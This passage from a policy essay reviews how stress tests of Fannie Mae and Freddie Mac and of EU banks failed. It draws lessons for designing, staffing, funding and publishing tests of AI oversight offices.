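Cygnus and Crimson Contagion at least identified real weaknesses, whereas the US government's stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee home loans, hid them. Congress ordered the test in 1992 and created an agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to run it. The test estimated whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of stress in the housing market combined with a large rise or fall in interest rates. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters from 2002 to mid-2008. In September 2008, the government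 took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and it never updated those estimates. In the older data, borrowers who put down less than 10% of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely.

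To separate this problem from the difficulty of predicting a crash, Frame and colleagues fed the old model the house prices that actually occurred. It still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, when the true figure at the end of 2007 was about 2%. Re-estimating the model every quarter, with data available at the time, would have roughly halved its errors during the crash.

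The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise slightly for ten quarters, a period when new loans become increasingly likely to default, and then fall 11% from their peak. They actually fell by about 18%. With the actual fall in prices and a better model, the test would have shown a shortage of capital almost two years before the takeover. That estimate relies on hindsight. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee a crash that few people expected, but they do criticize its assumption that prices would rise first.

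Even the improved test would have given its warning late, because it covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. An AI audit has the same gap if it covers only the models a developer runs on the day of the audit and leaves out the one the developer will release a month later.

The law required a test that anyone with the data could repeat, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any change then required a new public rulemaking. Frame and colleagues argue that publication turned the test into a compliance exercise and would have let the companies take risks that the model didn't measure. They don't show that the companies deliberately did so. OFHEO also had a political reason not to change the model. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998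 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 came with a condition that its director be replaced.

### Europe's healthy banks

In 2010, European governments needed to calm investors who doubted the region's banks. EU finance ministers ordered a stress test from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS, *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise*, 2010). Each bank calculated its own results and its national supervisor confirmed them. CEBS added cross-checks and a review by experts from other countries (CEBS, 2010), but the results still depended heavily on supervisors who had a stake in the reputations of their countries' banks.

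Only seven of the 91 banks in the EU's 2010 stress test failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Analysts had estimated up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*. Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later they were awaiting bailouts, as Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported. The broadcaster RTÉ noted that AIB had passed on the assumption that it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. An AI office could make the same mistake if it passed its own test by assuming it would soon hire three more people.

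A new body, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the 2011 test. The Irish finance ministry said the results should provide "comfort and reassurance", according to the government's news service, MerrionStreet. The Franco-Belgian lender Dexia passed and "emerged as one of the safest banks in Europe", according to the *Financial Times* (quoted in Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests*, 2011). Less than 12 weeks later, Dexia came close to collapse. Investors had been worried that a government would default on its debt, but the test included no such scenario. The EBA's chair admitted that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt (City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*).

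Two other banks that passed in 2011, Bankia in Spain and SNS in the Netherlands, later needed rescue. According to FIRSTonline, the EBA told the EU's auditors that it had done what its limited powers allowed. This defense has some force, but the test was still weak in 2018. EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble* reports that the auditors found that year's shocks milder than those of 2008, and that the EBA still lacked the staff to oversee the national supervisors it relied on. The audit itself, the European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019), reports in a heading that the test excluded certain risky banks.

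The people who ordered the test had good reason to hope for passes, because a government that announced a large shortfall might have frightened investors further and would have had to find the money. None of this proves that anyone chose a mild scenario to get good results.

### Testing the test

Predictable scenarios, outdated parameters and a sponsor who needed good news each call for a different precaution.

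OFHEO's rule had the advantage that a company could check whether the agency had treated it fairly. An AI oversight body can keep most of that advantage by publishing its method and pass mark in advance while keeping the individual cases secret. After each round, it can publish the cases it used and write new ones. People outside the body should write some of the cases, because staff tend to imagine failures they already know how to handle. Hallett similarly recommends that an outside red team challenge the plan for each pandemic exercise.

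Real events can show when a test has gone out of date. Suppose an office's tests suggest it misses 5% of serious incidents. Over the next year, journalists and victims reveal 12 incidents that developers had reported to the office, and its files show that it mishandled four. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of mishandling four or more would be only about 0.2%. The planted cases were probably easier than the real ones, and the office should withdraw its pass until it has tested itself on harder ones. OFHEO could have run a similar check every quarter by comparing the defaults it predicted with those that occurred.

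Testers can also run the test on a mechanism they have deliberately broken. They might remove the question about continuing harm from a copy of the reporting form, or give the reports to an official with no training. If the broken version passes, the test is too easy, and passing it doesn't justify relying on the real mechanism.

Because a test's sponsor may want good news, someone else should choose the cases and grade the results. An outsider should also register every test before it begins. Otherwise an agency could run five tests and publish only the one it passed.

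### Who should run the tests

| Tester | Independence | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Low | Full | It can choose easy cases |
| A legislature's auditor | High | Broad, by law | It can recommend repairs but not order them |
| An inspector general | Moderate | Full, including covert tests | The executive may be able to dismiss the inspector |
| Outside researchers | High, if neither the agency nor AI firms fund them | Whatever others grant them | They may lose access after a harsh report |
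| The regulated firms | Low | Their own staff and logs | They gain from a weak regulator |

An agency should test itself often, because it can plant a test case every month at little cost and repair small faults without publicity. But outsiders should not rely on the results. An inspector general works inside the executive branch and can test staff without warning, but may not have job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen federal inspectors general in one night.

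A legislature's auditor doesn't answer to the agency's superiors, so it is the best choice to commission the main test every year or two. But the agency may not act on the auditor's recommendations. The Sun Journal reported that HHS had implemented only 33 of the 115 recommendations GAO had made to it about public health emergencies since fiscal year 2007. GAO later recommended that HHS create a department-wide program for learning from its own emergencies, and in January 2026 it still listed that recommendation as only partially addressed. A legislature could give its auditor more influence by requiring the agency head to explain every missed deadline at a public hearing.

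Few legislative auditors understand frontier AI, so they should hire outside researchers to write and grade the cases. The auditor's legal powers would give the researchers access they couldn't get alone. Firms should take part too, because an exercise without their real engineers and logs would be unrealistic. They can supply material and point out mistakes, but they shouldn't choose the cases or the pass mark. This would give them less influence than the European banks that calculated their own stress-test results or the Gujarat factories that hired their own pollution auditors.

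Funding for the tests has to be secure as well. Congress set OFHEO's budget each year, so the companies' allies there could threaten to cut it whenever the agency upset them. New York already charges large developers for its AI office's costs, and it could set aside a fixed share of that charge for tests that the state comptroller commissions. The sum should cover several years, so that nobody can punish a bad result by cutting funding for the next test.

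### When to publish

Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus show the harm secrecy can do. Social care was one of Cygnus's main concerns, yet private care home providers couldn't learn from the results. England's Local Government Association saw the report only in 2020, after another organization went to court, and didn't hear of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local plans. HHS instructed people to keep the Crimson Contagion report in a locked container when unattended. A member of the public who requested it in May 2020 received it that September.

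Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of an exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, naming who will take each step, unless national security prevents it. The British government aims to meet the three-month limit for its largest exercises but says publication may take up to 12 months (Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The government also tracks its promises to the inquiry on a public dashboard, according to the UK Government's reply to a later report. Repairs still have to be retested to show that they work, because a dashboard can show only that officials consider them finished.

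An AI oversight body can share results in stages. The agency and the legislature's auditor see them at once, so the auditor can check whether the agency acts on them. After 90 days, the auditor publishes the miss rate, the false alarm rate, the type of each fault and who is responsible for each repair. Details that would help a firm exploit a fault can wait until the agency has fixed it. If the agency needs more time, it should have to ask the auditor, who has no reason to hide an embarrassing result.

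### Delay, false confidence and scarce staff

Opponents of a rule may demand that it pass a test before it takes effect, then argue for years about the test. OFHEO's history gives some support to this worry. The law requiring its stress test dates from 1992, but the test didn't take effect until 2002. In the meantime, the companies OFHEO regulated had no risk-based capital requirement.

A legislature can prevent this by fixing the date on which firms' duties begin and using the test only to decide how far officials should rely on the mechanism. If ten serious incidents happen in six months, an office that handles 60% of them will deal with six, but it may deal with none if the legislature postpones the reporting duty for those six months while the office improves. Postponement makes sense only when the mechanism would do damage, for example by exposing reporters' names, or would replace a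 better safeguard. Testing a draft rule often needn't cause any delay, because testers can find its faults while the legislature debates it.

A pass can also make people careless. In 2002, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded, in a paper in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, that if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met OFHEO's standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". But people can be overconfident without a pass. In 2019, many people thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, although Cygnus had shown the opposite. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, knew about Cygnus but felt reassured because a board was working on it.

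The best protection is to make every pass narrow and temporary. New York's office might announce that in spring 2027 it correctly handled 58 of 60 planted reports, none of which involved a developer that lied, and that the result expires after a year. It would expire sooner if the law changed or many staff left. A minister or journalist could still quote the 58 and omit the rest, so the office should state the limits in the same sentence as the score.

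The most practical objection to stress-testing is that the few people who understand frontier AI should spend their time examining models. Hallett concedes that exercises are expensive and can distract officials from urgent work. Whether testing justifies a staff position depends on how well the office already acts on what it learns.

Suppose evaluators send an office 20 serious findings a year and it acts properly on half of them. One more evaluator might produce two more findings, of which the office would act on one. If the same salary paid for a tester whose work raised the office's success rate from 50% to 70%, the office would act on four more. If the office already acted on 95% of findings and a tester could raise this only to 97%, hiring the evaluator would be better, because the office would act on 1.9 more findings with the evaluator and 0.4 more with the tester.

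Nobody knows which case applies to a new office until somebody tests it, so the first test should be small. Auditors and lawyers can plant ten reports, time the responses and check the phone numbers without knowing how to evaluate a model. They would need an AI specialist for perhaps two days to check that the reports are realistic and judge whether the officials understood them.
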